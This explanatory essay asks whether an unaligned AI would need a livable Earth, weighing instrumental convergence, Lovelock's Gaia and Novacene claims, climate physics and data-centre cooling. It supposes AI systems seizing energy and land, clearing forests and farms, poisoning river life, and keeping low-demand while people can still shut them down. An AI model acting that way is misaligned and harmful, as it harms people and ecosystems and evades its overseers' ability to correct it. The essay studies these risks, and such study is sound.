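# Would an unaligned AI need a livable Earth? Heat, energy, minerals and the biosphere

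## What does it mean to say that an AI would need a livable Earth?

AI runs on machines that take electricity, metals, water and land from the same planet that supports eight billion people and millions of other species. Some researchers expect that AI systems may one day pursue goals of their own and control a large share of the world's industry. Some people hope that such systems would look after the Earth out of self-interest. The simplest argument for this is that computers overheat and a hotter planet makes them harder to cool, so an AI would protect the climate, which would benefit everything alive. James Lovelock, who originated the Gaia hypothesis, held a more elaborate version in which the machines need living things to keep the planet cool.

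An AI would need to keep its chips cool, but that does not by itself mean it would need a livable Earth. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, and operators must remove that heat or the chip slows down and eventually fails. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a single rack of servers in an AI data centre sheds as much heat as 30 natural gas boilers. Operators can cool a building without cooling the planet, as they already do at data centres in the Arizona desert. A cool planet also need not support life, since Mars is colder than almost anywhere on Earth and, as far as anyone knows, lifeless.

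The hope that an AI would need a livable Earth often combines two claims. The dependence argument is that an AI would protect living things because it relies on them, for example to feed the people who repair its machines. The weaker shared-conditions argument is that an AI would protect the climate, air and water because its machines need the same conditions as life does. This second argument could hold even if the AI had no use for living things.

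### Why almost any goal calls for energy and materials

An unaligned AI here means one whose goals do not include human welfare or the survival of other life, except where these serve its other goals. Many writers use the term more broadly, for any AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended. An unaligned AI need not be hostile. It might care only about proving theorems, or only about the balance of a bank account.

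Such an AI would still have a reason to secure energy and materials, because they are useful for nearly any goal. With twice the electricity and twice the chips, the theorem-prover can search for twice as many proofs at once. Even an AI whose only aim is to keep one statue intact for as long as possible could always use more power and metal to lower the risk a little further, for example by adding another guard, stocking spare parts or improving its early warning of earthquakes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "instrumental convergence" for this pattern, in which agents with very different ends have reason to pursue the same means.

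Energy is useful for an especially wide range of goals, since a sufficiently advanced economy could turn it directly into thought and labour. In a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, Carl Shulman, who studies how AI might transform the economy, estimated that harvesting 5 or 10 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth would yield about a million watts for every person alive. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so Wiblin and Shulman note that if computers became as efficient as brains, this would run the equivalent of 50,000 brains per person. Shulman was describing an economy that people build for their own benefit, but the arithmetic is the same whoever owns the machines. He expects building to stop when another solar panel or computer is no longer worth building, and this probably applies to an unaligned AI too. The AI would judge that worth in theorems or statue-years, and would count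 damage to a forest only if it made those harder to get.

Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources, but there are exceptions. An AI with a task it can finish, and no interest in anything afterwards, has little use for more resources than the task requires. An AI whose goals include leaving things alone also has little use for extra resources. Even an AI with a reason to acquire resources may do better by asking for nothing if people can easily shut it down. The argument suggests that AIs would tend to seek resources, but it doesn't show how hard or how fast they would do so.

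If an AI secures whatever its goals require, it will secure living things when its goals require them. This argument therefore supports the hope that an AI would preserve living things as much as the fear that it would not. The disagreement is about whether an AI's goals would require living things.

### Four ways an AI's needs can relate to living things

An AI can depend on living things, need the same conditions as they do, be unaffected by them, or compete with them for the same resources. A river valley with some farms, a forest and an AI's data centre can illustrate these four relationships.

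An AI that depends on human technicians to keep its servers running also depends on the farms that feed them. If a blight attacks the wheat, the AI has a strong reason to help cure it and to protect the insects and soil organisms the harvest relies on. It has no such reason to protect species it doesn't depend on, such as a forest orchid that contributes nothing to the harvest.

If robots replaced the technicians but the data centre still drew its cooling water from the river, the AI and the fish would both need the river to stay cool and full, and the AI would act to keep it flowing in a drought. But mussels and algae clog cooling pipes, and power stations commonly dose their water with chlorine to kill them. The AI would have the same reason to poison some of the river's life, even while it kept the river cool and full.

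An unaffected AI, one that doesn't need a livable Earth, might run on its own reactor in a sealed vault or in orbit. It would do nothing about a drought in a river valley because it has no stake in the valley. It would also have no motive to cause a drought, so the valley is safe from it as long as the side effects of its activities elsewhere don't reach the river.

Competition begins when the AI wants the valley floor for solar panels. It clears the wheat and the trees so that the sunlight can power computers instead. It could do this without being mistaken about anything or wishing the farmers harm.

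An unaligned AI would have a practical reason to keep Earth livable only if it depended on living things, or if it needed physical conditions close enough to those life requires. Either reason could disappear. If trees cool a valley but a machine can do it with fewer resources, an AI that valued the trees for their cooling no longer has a reason to keep them. If the AI can enclose its hardware or redesign it to run hot, it no longer needs the conditions that life needs. Several AIs sharing one atmosphere would also face a free-rider problem familiar from human climate politics, because each would benefit from a stable climate whoever maintained it and would prefer that another did the work.

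In practice, several of these relations would hold for the same AI at once. It might need the technicians, share the river and compete for the land, and what it did about the valley would depend on which of these mattered most.

The balance also shifts as the AI grows, though not necessarily in one direction. The operator of a single data centre cannot measurably affect the climate, so it has little reason to try, however much heat adds to its costs. If an AI ran most of the world's industry, its emissions would damage its own machines, so growth could, up to a point, strengthen its interest in a stable climate. But growth also brings robots that replace technicians, and a need for more land. An AI could therefore go from dependence to competition without any change in its goals.

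### Livable for whom

"Livable" can describe very different planets. People can survive in places that support almost nothing else, such as Antarctic research stations, if food and fuel come from somewhere more habitable. Complex ecosystems, meaning forests, reefs, grasslands and the animals in them, need oxygen, liquid water and tolerable temperatures across large regions for long periods.

People and ecosystems need overlapping but not identical conditions. About 50 million years ago, life was abundant and relatives of the alligator lived in the Arctic, but the tropics might have been dangerously hot for people, who overheat when the air is too warm and humid for sweat to evaporate.

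Microbes can live in conditions that would kill people. Some grow at deep-sea vents in water above 100 °C, which the pressure keeps from boiling, and others live kilometres down in rock without sunlight. For roughly three billion years microbes were the main or only life on Earth, and for much of that time the air had almost no oxygen. If an AI returned the planet to such a state, life on Earth would continue but every human would die.

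Habitable here means able to support humans and complex ecosystems, not just microbes. Any claim about how much an AI could do before the planet became unlivable depends heavily on where the threshold is set. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) places it at a surface temperature of 100 °C, the boiling point of water, but the Earth would stop supporting humans and complex ecosystems long before it got that hot. An AI that kept conditions on Earth within the range its machines could tolerate would protect people and forests only if they could survive throughout that range.

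### A scale of power

Whether an AI's needs clash with those of living things depends heavily on how much power it uses. Power is the energy used each second, measured in watts, and a resting human body uses about 100 watts. A conventional data centre uses 10 to 25 million watts (megawatts, MW), according to the IEA. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle first, at about 1,037 MW in November 2026, or roughly one gigawatt (GW). The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI's figure estimates how much power the computing hardware can draw, which may be more than it is drawing at a given moment. It leaves out cooling, which together with other overheads typically adds about a fifth at the biggest companies' sites. Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin for 2028 that is more than twice the size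 of New Carlisle.

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 for AI and everything else, the IEA reports, an average of about 55 GW. That was 17 per cent more than the year before, and consumption by AI-focused centres grew by 50 per cent. World electricity consumption in 2025 was 28,600 terawatt-hours, by the figures in the IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026), so data centres accounted for about 1.7 per cent. The agency's analysis of AI and energy projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. A later IEA scenario, which Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reported in November, puts the figure at roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours, an average of 114 GW.

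Humanity uses 633 exajoules of energy a year, according to Nachtrieb and Smith, including electricity and fuel for vehicles, furnaces and heating. That is about 20 trillion watts, or 20 terawatts (TW). Data centres use about 0.3 per cent of this, excluding the energy used by the mines and chip factories that supply them, which is counted elsewhere in the total.

Plant growth is a natural measure of the living world's energy supply, because the energy that plants and algae store in new tissue feeds nearly every animal. Worldwide, plants and algae add about 100 billion tonnes of carbon a year to their tissues, after subtracting what they burn to stay alive. At around 40 billion joules per tonne of carbon, that is roughly 130 TW, with a little over half of it on land. Human energy use is already about a sixth of the total.

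Sunlight is far larger than either. About 173,000 TW reaches the top of the atmosphere, and the Earth absorbs about 121,000 TW of it.

| | Average power | Compared with humanity's energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Largest AI data centre (capacity, November 2026) | 1 GW | 1/20,000 |
| All data centres (2025) | 55 GW | 1/360 |
| Humanity | 20 TW | 1 |
| Plant growth worldwide | about 130 TW | 6–7 times |
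| Sunlight that Earth absorbs | about 121,000 TW | 6,000 times |

The last two rows show that plants store only about a thousandth of the absorbed sunlight. Most of the rest warms the ground and the sea, evaporates the water that falls as rain and drives the winds. It isn't spare, because plants depend on these processes as well as on the light that strikes their leaves. An AI the size of today's whole data-centre industry would use only a tiny share of this energy. But Wiblin and Shulman discuss harvesting 5 to 10 per cent of the incoming sunlight, which is 9,000 to 17,000 TW, or at least 65 times the energy of all plant growth.

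### Waste heat and albedo

Energy does not vanish after use. The electricity in a computer, the fuel in a truck and the food in an animal all end as heat, and this is waste heat. A cooling system only moves it, from the chip to the air or to a river. The planet as a whole can lose heat in just one way, by radiating it to space as infrared light, and it radiates faster only by becoming warmer. (Greenhouse warming is a separate process, in which gases such as carbon dioxide slow the escape of heat, whatever its source.)

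How much heat the planet has to shed depends partly on its albedo, the share of sunlight it reflects. Earth's albedo is about 0.3, mostly because of clouds, though ice and bright ground also contribute. Reflected light does not warm the planet, so Earth absorbs only 121,000 TW of the 173,000 TW of sunlight that reaches it.

An AI's choice of power source affects how much it heats the planet. Coal, nuclear fission and fusion release energy stored in matter, so their heat adds to what the Sun supplies. Solar panels mostly capture energy that would have warmed the ground anyway, and the computers they power release it as heat. But panels are dark, so they can still add some heat. Pale desert sand can reflect a third or more of the light that strikes it, and a panel placed over it absorbs sunlight that would otherwise have gone back to space.

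## Would machines need living things to keep the planet cool?

The best-known case that AI would need the biosphere, meaning all living things on Earth together with the air, water and soil they live in, comes from James Lovelock's book *Novacene* (2019). Lovelock, a chemist and inventor who died in 2022, expected AI to develop into electronic beings that design and build themselves. He called them cyborgs, although they would have no flesh. His argument has four steps:

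1. The Sun is slowly brightening, and the extra heat will eventually make Earth too hot unless something offsets it.
2. Living things have offset it so far, mainly by removing carbon dioxide from the air.
3. Electronic beings need a cool Earth as much as humans do.
4. Out of self-interest, therefore, they will protect living things, including people.

This is the dependence argument applied to the climate.

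In the extract in Peter Fisk's *James Lovelock at 100* (2019), Lovelock puts the upper temperature limit for both organic and electronic life close to 50 °C. He grants that electronics could in theory stand perhaps 200 °C, but he thinks that above about 50 °C an Earth with oceans becomes too corrosive for anything to last. In *Gaia's Fever*, another extract from the book, he gives a figure of 47 °C and describes what he expects beyond it. Water vapour traps heat, which evaporates more water, until the surface lies under supercritical steam, a fluid that dissolves rock, and Earth ends up like Venus. The limit applies to the average temperature of the whole planet, now about 15 °C, although he introduces it with weather charts from the summer of 2018, when individual places reached 47 °C. He thought it very unlikely that the average would get near 47 °C in the imaginable future.

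Lovelock also wrote that cyborgs will need the organic world to regulate the climate only "initially at least", in *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an extract published in Nautilus. This gives machines a reason to delay doing without living things, but no reason to keep them permanently, and Lovelock did not expect them to. Powell (2019), in *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*, describes the later stages of the book, in which electronic "plants" that generate power replace green ones. "Eventually, organic Gaia will probably die," Lovelock writes. It is unclear how long he thought this would take. Powell reports that the cyborg era could last a billion years or so, while Bryan Appleyard, who worked on the book with Lovelock, puts it at about a century in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia*.

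### Gaia and Daisyworld

Lovelock's confidence that living things cool the planet came from the Gaia hypothesis, which he developed in the 1970s with the biologist Lynn Margulis. In its weak form, the hypothesis is that living things strongly influence the air and the climate. In its stronger form, it is that they tend to regulate the planet in ways that keep it fit for life. Lovelock pointed out that the Sun has brightened by about 20 per cent in 3.5 billion years, yet the oceans have neither boiled away nor frozen for good.

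Many biologists doubted that organisms competing to reproduce could end up regulating a planet. In 1983 Lovelock and the atmospheric scientist Andrew Watson answered with Daisyworld, a computer model of a planet with two species, black and white daisies. *Maximisation Principles and Daisyworld* lists albedos of 0.25 for black daisies, 0.75 for white daisies and 0.5 for bare ground. Both species grow only between 5 and 40 °C, and best at 22.5 °C.

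The planet's temperature T follows from the balance between the sunlight it absorbs and the heat it radiates:

S × L × (1 − A) = σT⁴

Here S is a reference level of sunlight, 917 watts per square metre, L is the star's brightness relative to that level, A is the planet's albedo and σ is a physical constant. In *Modeling structural change in spatial system dynamics* (2014), black patches of daisies are warmer than the planet's average and white patches are cooler.

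While the star is faint, black daisies do better because they warm themselves. As they spread, they darken the planet, which warms it further. When the star brightens, the black daisies overheat and white ones replace them, reflecting more light and cooling the planet. This keeps the temperature within the range in which daisies can live, although neither species aims to regulate it.

The daisies can regulate the temperature only up to a certain stellar brightness. On a bare planet, the temperature would pass 40 °C once the star reached about 1.19 times its reference brightness. With the model's standard growth and death rates, white daisies survive until about 1.56 times the reference brightness, when the planet is still only about 31 °C. If the star brightens further, some daisies die, the darker ground they leave behind warms the planet, and more die. The temperature then jumps to about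 62 °C.

The Daisyworld model shows that living things can regulate a planet's temperature without planning to. But its white daisies cool the planet only by reflecting sunlight, which white paint would also do.

Earth scientists now accept the weak form of the Gaia hypothesis. The study of Earth as a system of interacting air, water, ice, rock and life is an established field, as the London Review of Books' *Our Cyborg Progeny* notes in an otherwise critical review of *Novacene*. The dispute is over whether life tends to stabilise the climate in its own favour. Richard Dawkins objected that natural selection works on things that compete, which planets do not. He argued that selection could have produced Gaia only in a "Universe full of dead planets" (recounted in *Gaia as Solaris*, 2022). *A Gaian Habitable Zone* (2023) replies that selection can act on networks of species within one planet.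 Networks that undermine their own growth give way to others that don't, so periods of disruption are part of how regulation arises.

Watson later moved away from Lovelock's view. He suggested that complex life could have evolved only on a planet whose climate had stayed stable for a very long time, so any observer would find a stable past, whether or not life caused it. If he is right, billions of years of mild temperatures are weak evidence that living things will keep Earth cool in future, and a machine would be unwise to count on them to do so.

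Organisms have also made conditions worse. About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen from photosynthetic microbes probably destroyed much of the methane that had kept the planet warm, and ice may have spread almost to the equator. In the simulations in *A Biotic Habitable Zone* (2023), the same feedbacks between microbes and climate can keep a planet habitable or make it uninhabitable, and microbes can degrade conditions that were ideal at the start.

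### How rock and living things remove carbon dioxide

On the real Earth, rock weathering is the main long-term cooling mechanism. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026) describe the cycle in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*. Volcanoes release carbon dioxide, which dissolves in rain and makes it slightly acidic. The rain reacts with silicate rocks, the most common kind, and rivers carry the dissolved calcium and bicarbonate to the sea. There, plankton, shellfish and corals turn them into shells and skeletons of calcium carbonate, which pile up on the seabed as chalk and limestone. The sinking seabed eventually carries some of this rock into the Earth's mantle, where heat drives the carbon dioxide out again, and volcanoes return it to the air.

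The cycle works as a thermostat because warmth speeds up weathering. If the planet heats up, rain dissolves rock faster, carbon dioxide levels fall and the planet cools. If it freezes, weathering almost stops and carbon dioxide from volcanoes builds up until the ice melts. But the thermostat takes around half a million years to respond.

Plants speed up weathering. Their roots break up rock, hold water against it and fill the soil with carbon dioxide, often at many times the concentration in the air. Roots, fungi and bacteria also release acids that attack minerals directly. If all this stopped, volcanoes would for a while release more carbon dioxide than weathering removed. The gas would build up and warm the planet until bare rock weathered fast enough to restore the balance. A lifeless Earth would settle at a higher temperature, but weathering would still regulate that temperature. The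 seabed part of the cycle doesn't strictly need life either, since calcium carbonate forms by itself once seawater holds enough calcium and carbonate.

It is uncertain how much hotter Earth would be without life. In 1989 David Schwartzman and Tyler Volk estimated that it would be about 15 °C hotter if organisms speed up weathering tenfold, and about 45 °C hotter if they speed it up a thousandfold. The higher figure would bring the average to around 60 °C and prove Lovelock right. In *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies*, however, Gilbert-Janizek, Barnes and colleagues (2026) simulated Earth's core, mantle, crust and climate without any life. After 4.5 billion years, the simulation matched 19 measured properties of the pre-industrial Earth, including an average surface temperature of about 14 °C.

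Lovelock wrote that an Earth without life would be "far too hot" to inhabit, but the simulation suggests otherwise. The simulation doesn't settle the question, because geologists can measure weathering only on a planet covered in living things and must infer how fast rock would weather without them. Gilbert-Janizek and colleagues count a planet as habitable if it has liquid water on its surface. Their lifeless Earth would have almost no oxygen, so people could not live there, but machines might.

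### One per cent in a hundred million years

Scientists agree that the Sun is brightening. As hydrogen fuses into helium, the Sun's core grows denser, which makes fusion run faster. Haqq-Misra and Wolf use an increase of about 10 per cent over the next billion years, or roughly 1 per cent every 100 million years. Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over the whole surface, so a 1 per cent increase adds 2.4 watts per square metre.

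The greenhouse gases and other pollutants people have added since 1750 cause a net warming of about 3 watts per square metre. Over the next century, the brightening Sun will add only two to three millionths of a watt per square metre. An AI worried about heat in this century or the next would therefore focus on emissions, and could deal with them by running on something other than fossil fuels.

Living things do have some effect on that shorter timescale. Land plants and the oceans absorb about half of the carbon dioxide that people emit, and the world's plants hold around 450 billion tonnes of carbon. If all the carbon in plants entered the air at once, the added carbon dioxide would trap about 2 watts per square metre before the oceans absorbed some of it, which is nearly as much as 100 million years of solar brightening would add. An AI that wanted to avoid extra heat would therefore have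 a good reason not to burn the forests, but it could bury the timber instead.

Lovelock told Powell, in *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future*, that cyborgs "may not worry" about the distant future because they would think at least 10,000 times faster than people. At that speed, 100 million years would feel like a trillion. This undercuts his argument that cyborgs would value living things because the Sun is brightening. But a machine that thinks fast need not be short-sighted. The AI that guards a statue has a reason to care about the Sun in 100 million years, though it would also have all that time to invent another way of staying cool.

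An AI would eventually need another way to cool the planet, because the biosphere cannot offset the brightening of the Sun indefinitely. In 1982 Lovelock and Michael Whitfield estimated that plants had only another 100 million years before weathering left too little carbon dioxide for most of them to grow. Haqq-Misra and Wolf use a three-dimensional climate model to study two extreme cases. If weathering responds strongly to warmth, the temperature stays constant, but in 1.35 billion years carbon dioxide falls to 10 parts per million, the usual limit for the hardiest crops and grasses. Some plants might survive down to 1 part per million, which would give them 1.84 billion years. If weathering responds weakly, carbon dioxide stays level and the planet heats up, passing 65 °C, too hot for any land plant, in 1.87 billion years.

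*Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) reports that the evidence currently favours a weak response, and concludes that land plants will die of heat rather than a lack of carbon dioxide. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) adds reactions between seawater and the ocean floor to the calculation and finds that they are unlikely to change the estimate much. These estimates give the biosphere much longer than Lovelock expected, but they weaken his case, because with a weak response living things and rocks do little to hold the temperature down as the Sun brightens. A machine that wanted a cool planet a billion years from now would have to cool it some other way.

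### Mirrors, particles and crushed rock

Lovelock knew that machines could cool the planet without living things. He wrote that geoengineering projects "will be well within the capacity of electronic life" and suggested that cyborgs might put up mirrors to reflect sunlight. Mirrors on the ground would be an inefficient way to do this. A square metre of bright surface in a desert reflects roughly 100 watts more to space than bare sand, so offsetting a 1 per cent brighter Sun would take about 12 million square kilometres, an area larger than the Sahara.

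Reflective particles high in the atmosphere would take up no land. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, its sulphur dioxide formed a haze there that cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or two. The World Meteorological Organization's 2022 assessment of the ozone layer estimated that each degree of cooling would take 8 to 16 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. A 1 per cent brighter Sun would warm the planet by about 2 °C, so offsetting it would take 16 to 32 million tonnes a year, less than people already release nearer the ground. Wake Smith, who studies the economics of such schemes, estimated in 2020 that aircraft could deliver the particles for about $18 billion a year per degree.

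For larger increases, a machine could shade the planet from space. The astronomer Roger Angel calculated in 2006 that thin screens totalling about 20 million tonnes, placed between the Earth and the Sun, could block 1.8 per cent of sunlight for around 50 years. By the same figures, offsetting the 10 per cent increase in sunlight expected over the next billion years would take about 110 million tonnes of screens, roughly the mass of steel the world produces in three weeks. Today's rockets could not put that much in place, but the Sun is brightening slowly enough to leave time to develop better ones.

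A machine could also take over the weathering. Volcanoes emit a few hundred million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about a hundredth of what people emit. Over long periods, natural processes remove about as much as volcanoes emit. A tonne of crushed basalt spread on warm, wet ground can take up around 0.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Even if every plant and microbe vanished and bare rock removed nothing, spreading about a billion tonnes of crushed basalt a year would roughly offset volcanic emissions. People already dig up tens of billions of tonnes of sand, gravel and stone every year.

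Some of these substitutes would protect living things too, and Haqq-Misra and Wolf mention technology as one way to extend the life of the biosphere. But cooling the planet wouldn't always keep living things healthy. Reflective particles leave carbon dioxide in the air, where it keeps making the oceans more acidic. That would harm corals and shellfish but not most machines.

An AI could take the climate very seriously and still clear forests, because they take up land that it could use for other things. Suppose it replaced a square kilometre of tropical forest with solar panels, which would generate about 10 megawatts on average in a sunny place. The trees and their roots hold around 55,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and might remove another 370 tonnes a year. Machines that extract carbon dioxide from the air use about 2,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne. About 15 months of the panels' output could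 therefore power the removal of as much carbon dioxide as the forest had held. After that, less than 1 per cent of their output could make up for the forest's yearly uptake. This estimate leaves out forests' effects on clouds and rainfall, which can be large, but the margin is wide.

Lovelock paid little attention to this kind of competition. The Ecologist's *Gaia, cyborgs and the memory industry* suggests he may have overlooked how much energy AI would need. In an academic review of Lovelock's *Novacene*, Krzanowski (2021) also points out that cyborgs would probably need more energy than people do.

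Keeping the biosphere as insurance makes more sense. Organisms repair and replace themselves, run on sunlight and need no supervision, whereas a sulphur haze would thin out within a year or two of the last flight, and the warming it had suppressed would return. In *Gaia's Fever*, Lovelock worried mainly that an asteroid or a giant eruption might disable the living part of the cooling system when the planet was already warm. An AI with the same worry would want several independent ways of keeping the planet cool, and the biosphere is one it would not have to build. It is unclear how much of the biosphere it would need to keep for this purpose.

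### Which organisms, and are people among them?

The organisms that remove the most carbon dioxide are small or rooted. In the sea they include coccolithophores, single-celled algae with chalk plates, whose remains form the cliffs at Beachy Head in southern England. On land they are plants, along with the fungi and bacteria around their roots. Larger animals sometimes help. Whales feed at depth and defecate near the surface, as the London Review of Books describes, which fertilises algae that absorb carbon, but a ship could also spread fertiliser.

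Land plants appeared only about 470 million years ago, so for most of Earth's history rocks and microbes regulated carbon dioxide without them. To keep the planet cool, an AI might need only algae, soil microbes and plantations of a few fast-growing trees. Almost all of today's ecosystems could disappear without affecting the cooling.

People contribute nothing to cooling the planet, and at present they are warming it. Lovelock nevertheless wrote that cyborgs would be "eager to maintain our species as collaborators". His reason, given in the BBC Science Focus interview *James Lovelock*, was that humans play a part in the living system "more on the intelligence level than the metabolic level". But he also expected cyborgs to become thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than people, and it is hard to see what human intelligence would add. Krzanowski finds a more practical reason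 in Lovelock's book, that the first machines will need people because they cannot yet build themselves. That dependence on human labour would exist regardless of the Sun's heat. Lovelock's suggestion that cyborgs might keep people as curiosities, much as people keep plants at Kew Gardens, has nothing to do with cooling either.

### Oxygen, clean water and soil

Living things provide other services that people need, most obviously oxygen. Lovelock thought that cyborgs would find oxygen "a nuisance". It rusts steel and feeds fires, but engines and gas turbines need it to burn fuel. It also forms the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that would make plastics brittle. Even an AI that wanted oxygen would have little reason to keep plants for it, because the air already holds so much. Without green plants, reactions with rocks and volcanic gases would take a few million years to use it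 up, a much slower decline than the plummeting levels Powell describes.

Ecosystems that keep water clean would have a more immediate value. Forests and wetlands trap silt and slow floods, and in the 1990s New York City chose to protect the hills that supply its reservoirs because a filtration plant would have cost billions of dollars more. An AI with data centres downstream might make the same choice. Chip factories, however, need water far purer than any stream and have to treat it anyway. Desalination also takes little energy compared with running a large data centre. Computers drawing one gigawatt would need about 35,000 tonnes of water a day if they shed all their heat by evaporation. Producing that much fresh water from seawater takes around 4.4 megawatts, less than half of 1 per cent of the power the computers use.

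Plants also hold soil in place. Where they disappear, wind blows dust onto solar panels and rain washes silt into reservoirs and cooling-water intakes. An AI would have a reason to keep the ground around its equipment covered, but it could use gravel instead of plants, as builders in deserts already do. It would need fertile soil for crops only as long as it needed people.

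## Do computers need the temperatures, air and water that life needs?

The shared-conditions argument is that an AI would protect the climate, air and water because its machines need them. The most familiar example is cooling. A hotter planet makes computers harder to cool, but how much harder depends on how hot the chips can run and how their heat gets outdoors.

### From the chip to the outside air

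Heat flows by itself only from warmer things to cooler ones, so each stage of a cooling system has to be cooler than the one before. The chip is the hottest part. AI processors slow down to avoid damage at around 85 to 105 °C, depending on the model, and operators try to keep them well below that.

Liquid cools the newest AI servers. The chip designer NVIDIA cools its Rubin servers with a mixture of three parts water and one part propylene glycol, an antifreeze. The mixture flows through metal plates pressed against the processors. According to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, it can enter at up to 45 °C and leaves at about 55 °C. It then passes its heat to equipment outside the building.

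The simplest such equipment is a dry cooler, a large radiator with fans, which can typically bring the liquid to within 5 to 10 °C of the outside air. A cooling tower can cool it further by letting some of the water evaporate, but not below the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading on a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. On a 43 °C afternoon in Phoenix with 15 per cent humidity, the wet-bulb temperature is only about 23 °C. If neither method cools the liquid enough, the operator can run a chiller, a big refrigerator that uses electricity to move heat from cool water into warmer air.

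Warmer coolant lets operators do without chillers and evaporation for more of the year. In an interview for *Nvidia says its new data center design will fix AI’s water problem* (Munis, 2026), the computer scientist Andrew Chien gives 30 °C as the industry standard. A dry cooler can supply coolant at 30 °C only when the outside air is below about 20 to 25 °C, but it can supply coolant at 45 °C even when the air is at 35 °C. NVIDIA expects operators in some climates to need chillers for perhaps 1 per cent of the year.

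Cooling computers with hot water predates the current AI boom. Berkeley Lab's *ASHRAE Thermal Guidelines* (2015) sets out liquid-cooling classes from 2011, including one for water at up to 45 °C and another for hotter water. In 2010 IBM built a supercomputer, Aquasar, that was cooled with water at about 60 °C.

Air-cooled servers have stricter requirements. Most of the industry follows guidelines from ASHRAE, a society of heating and cooling engineers, which give two temperature ranges for the air entering a server. TechTarget's *Data center temperature and humidity guidelines* explains that the recommended range is best for the equipment, and that the equipment should still work within the wider allowable range. The recommended range is 18 to 27 °C. The allowable range is 15 to 32 °C for the strictest of the four standard classes and 5 to 45 °C for the most tolerant.

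Some operators run their data centres above the recommended temperature range. A letter from ASHRAE (2025) to the European Commission mentions a Facebook data centre running at 29.4 °C and a Microsoft one in Dublin at 35 °C. DCD's *The common misconceptions of using the ASHRAE thermal guidelines* lists reliability and the extra power that servers draw in warm air among the main reasons to stay cooler. Operators also want some margin in case the cooling fails.

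Densely packed air-cooled servers need cooler air than most people would choose. Their chips have about the same maximum temperature as other chips but give off more heat in less space. ASHRAE therefore created a separate class for them, with a recommended maximum of 22 °C and an allowable maximum of 25 °C, according to Upsite's *What You Need to Know About ASHRAE’s Fifth Edition of Thermal Guidelines*. Liquid cooling raises the limit by 20 °C, so an AI that could use it would have less interest in a cool planet than one that had only these air-cooled servers.

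### What an extra degree costs

A chiller needs more electricity the hotter the outside air is compared with the water it chills. NVIDIA cites an industry estimate that raising the chilled water's temperature by one degree cuts the cost of cooling energy by about 4 per cent. A day that is one degree hotter widens the temperature difference by the same amount, so it should add about 4 per cent to that cost.

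Cooling uses a small share of the electricity at a modern data centre. At the biggest companies' sites, overheads, including cooling, typically add a fifth to the electricity the computers use. Even if chillers used all of that extra electricity, one more degree outdoors would raise electricity use by less than 1 per cent, or about 8 megawatts for a gigawatt of computers.

Cooling the planet would cost an AI far more than it would save on cooling today's data centres. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. Even if a third of that went on cooling, which is probably too much, a degree of warming would add about 6.5 terawatt-hours a year, worth roughly $500 million at $80 per megawatt-hour. Wake Smith estimated that cooling the planet with sulphur particles would cost $18 billion a year per degree, about 35 times as much. On these figures, data centres would have to grow to around 2 terawatts,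 a tenth of humanity's energy use, before the savings on their cooling alone justified the expense.

A warmer climate would cost an AI money in other ways. Solar panels lose 0.3 to 0.4 per cent of their output for each degree they warm, power lines carry less current on hot days, and floods and storms damage equipment. These losses might give an AI a better reason to stabilise the climate than its cooling bills do, but they still look small compared with the effect of warming on crops. Chuang Zhao and colleagues estimated in 2017 that each degree of global warming cuts maize yields by about 7 per cent, wheat by 6 and rice by 3.

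People have a stricter limit. Sweat, like a cooling tower, cools by evaporation, so it can't cool the skin below the wet-bulb temperature. Skin has to stay at about 35 °C to draw heat out of the body, so a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C would kill even a healthy person resting in the shade within hours. In experiments at Pennsylvania State University, young adults began to overheat at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31 °C. A cooling tower that supplies coolant at 45 °C could still work at either wet-bulb temperature.

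In 2010 the climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber estimated that 11 to 12 °C of global warming would bring wet-bulb temperatures of 35 °C to the places where most people now live. At 4 per cent per degree, that much warming would raise a data centre's electricity use for cooling by a little over half and its total electricity use by around a tenth. This rough extrapolation ignores damage to everything outside the building, but it suggests that outdoor heat could become deadly to people long before computers became impractical to cool.

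### Would a more efficient computer care more about cold?

Physics sets a minimum energy for some of what computers do, and that minimum is lower in the cold. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. A bit can be 0 or 1, and erasing it leaves it in one known state whatever it was before. The number of possible states halves, and the surroundings have to gain at least a matching amount of disorder, in the form of heat. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, use the result as one of several physical ceilings on how fast AI could improve:

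E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.693.

| Temperature | Least energy to erase one bit | Compared with 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| 250 K (−23 °C) | 2.39 × 10⁻²¹ joules | 17% less |
| 300 K (27 °C) | 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules | – |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 3.35 × 10⁻²¹ joules | 17% more |

Cooling the surroundings by one degree from 300 K would reduce the minimum energy by a third of 1 per cent. The temperatures in the table range from an Arctic winter to well above the point at which a planet starts losing its oceans, and the minimum changes by only 40 per cent across that range.

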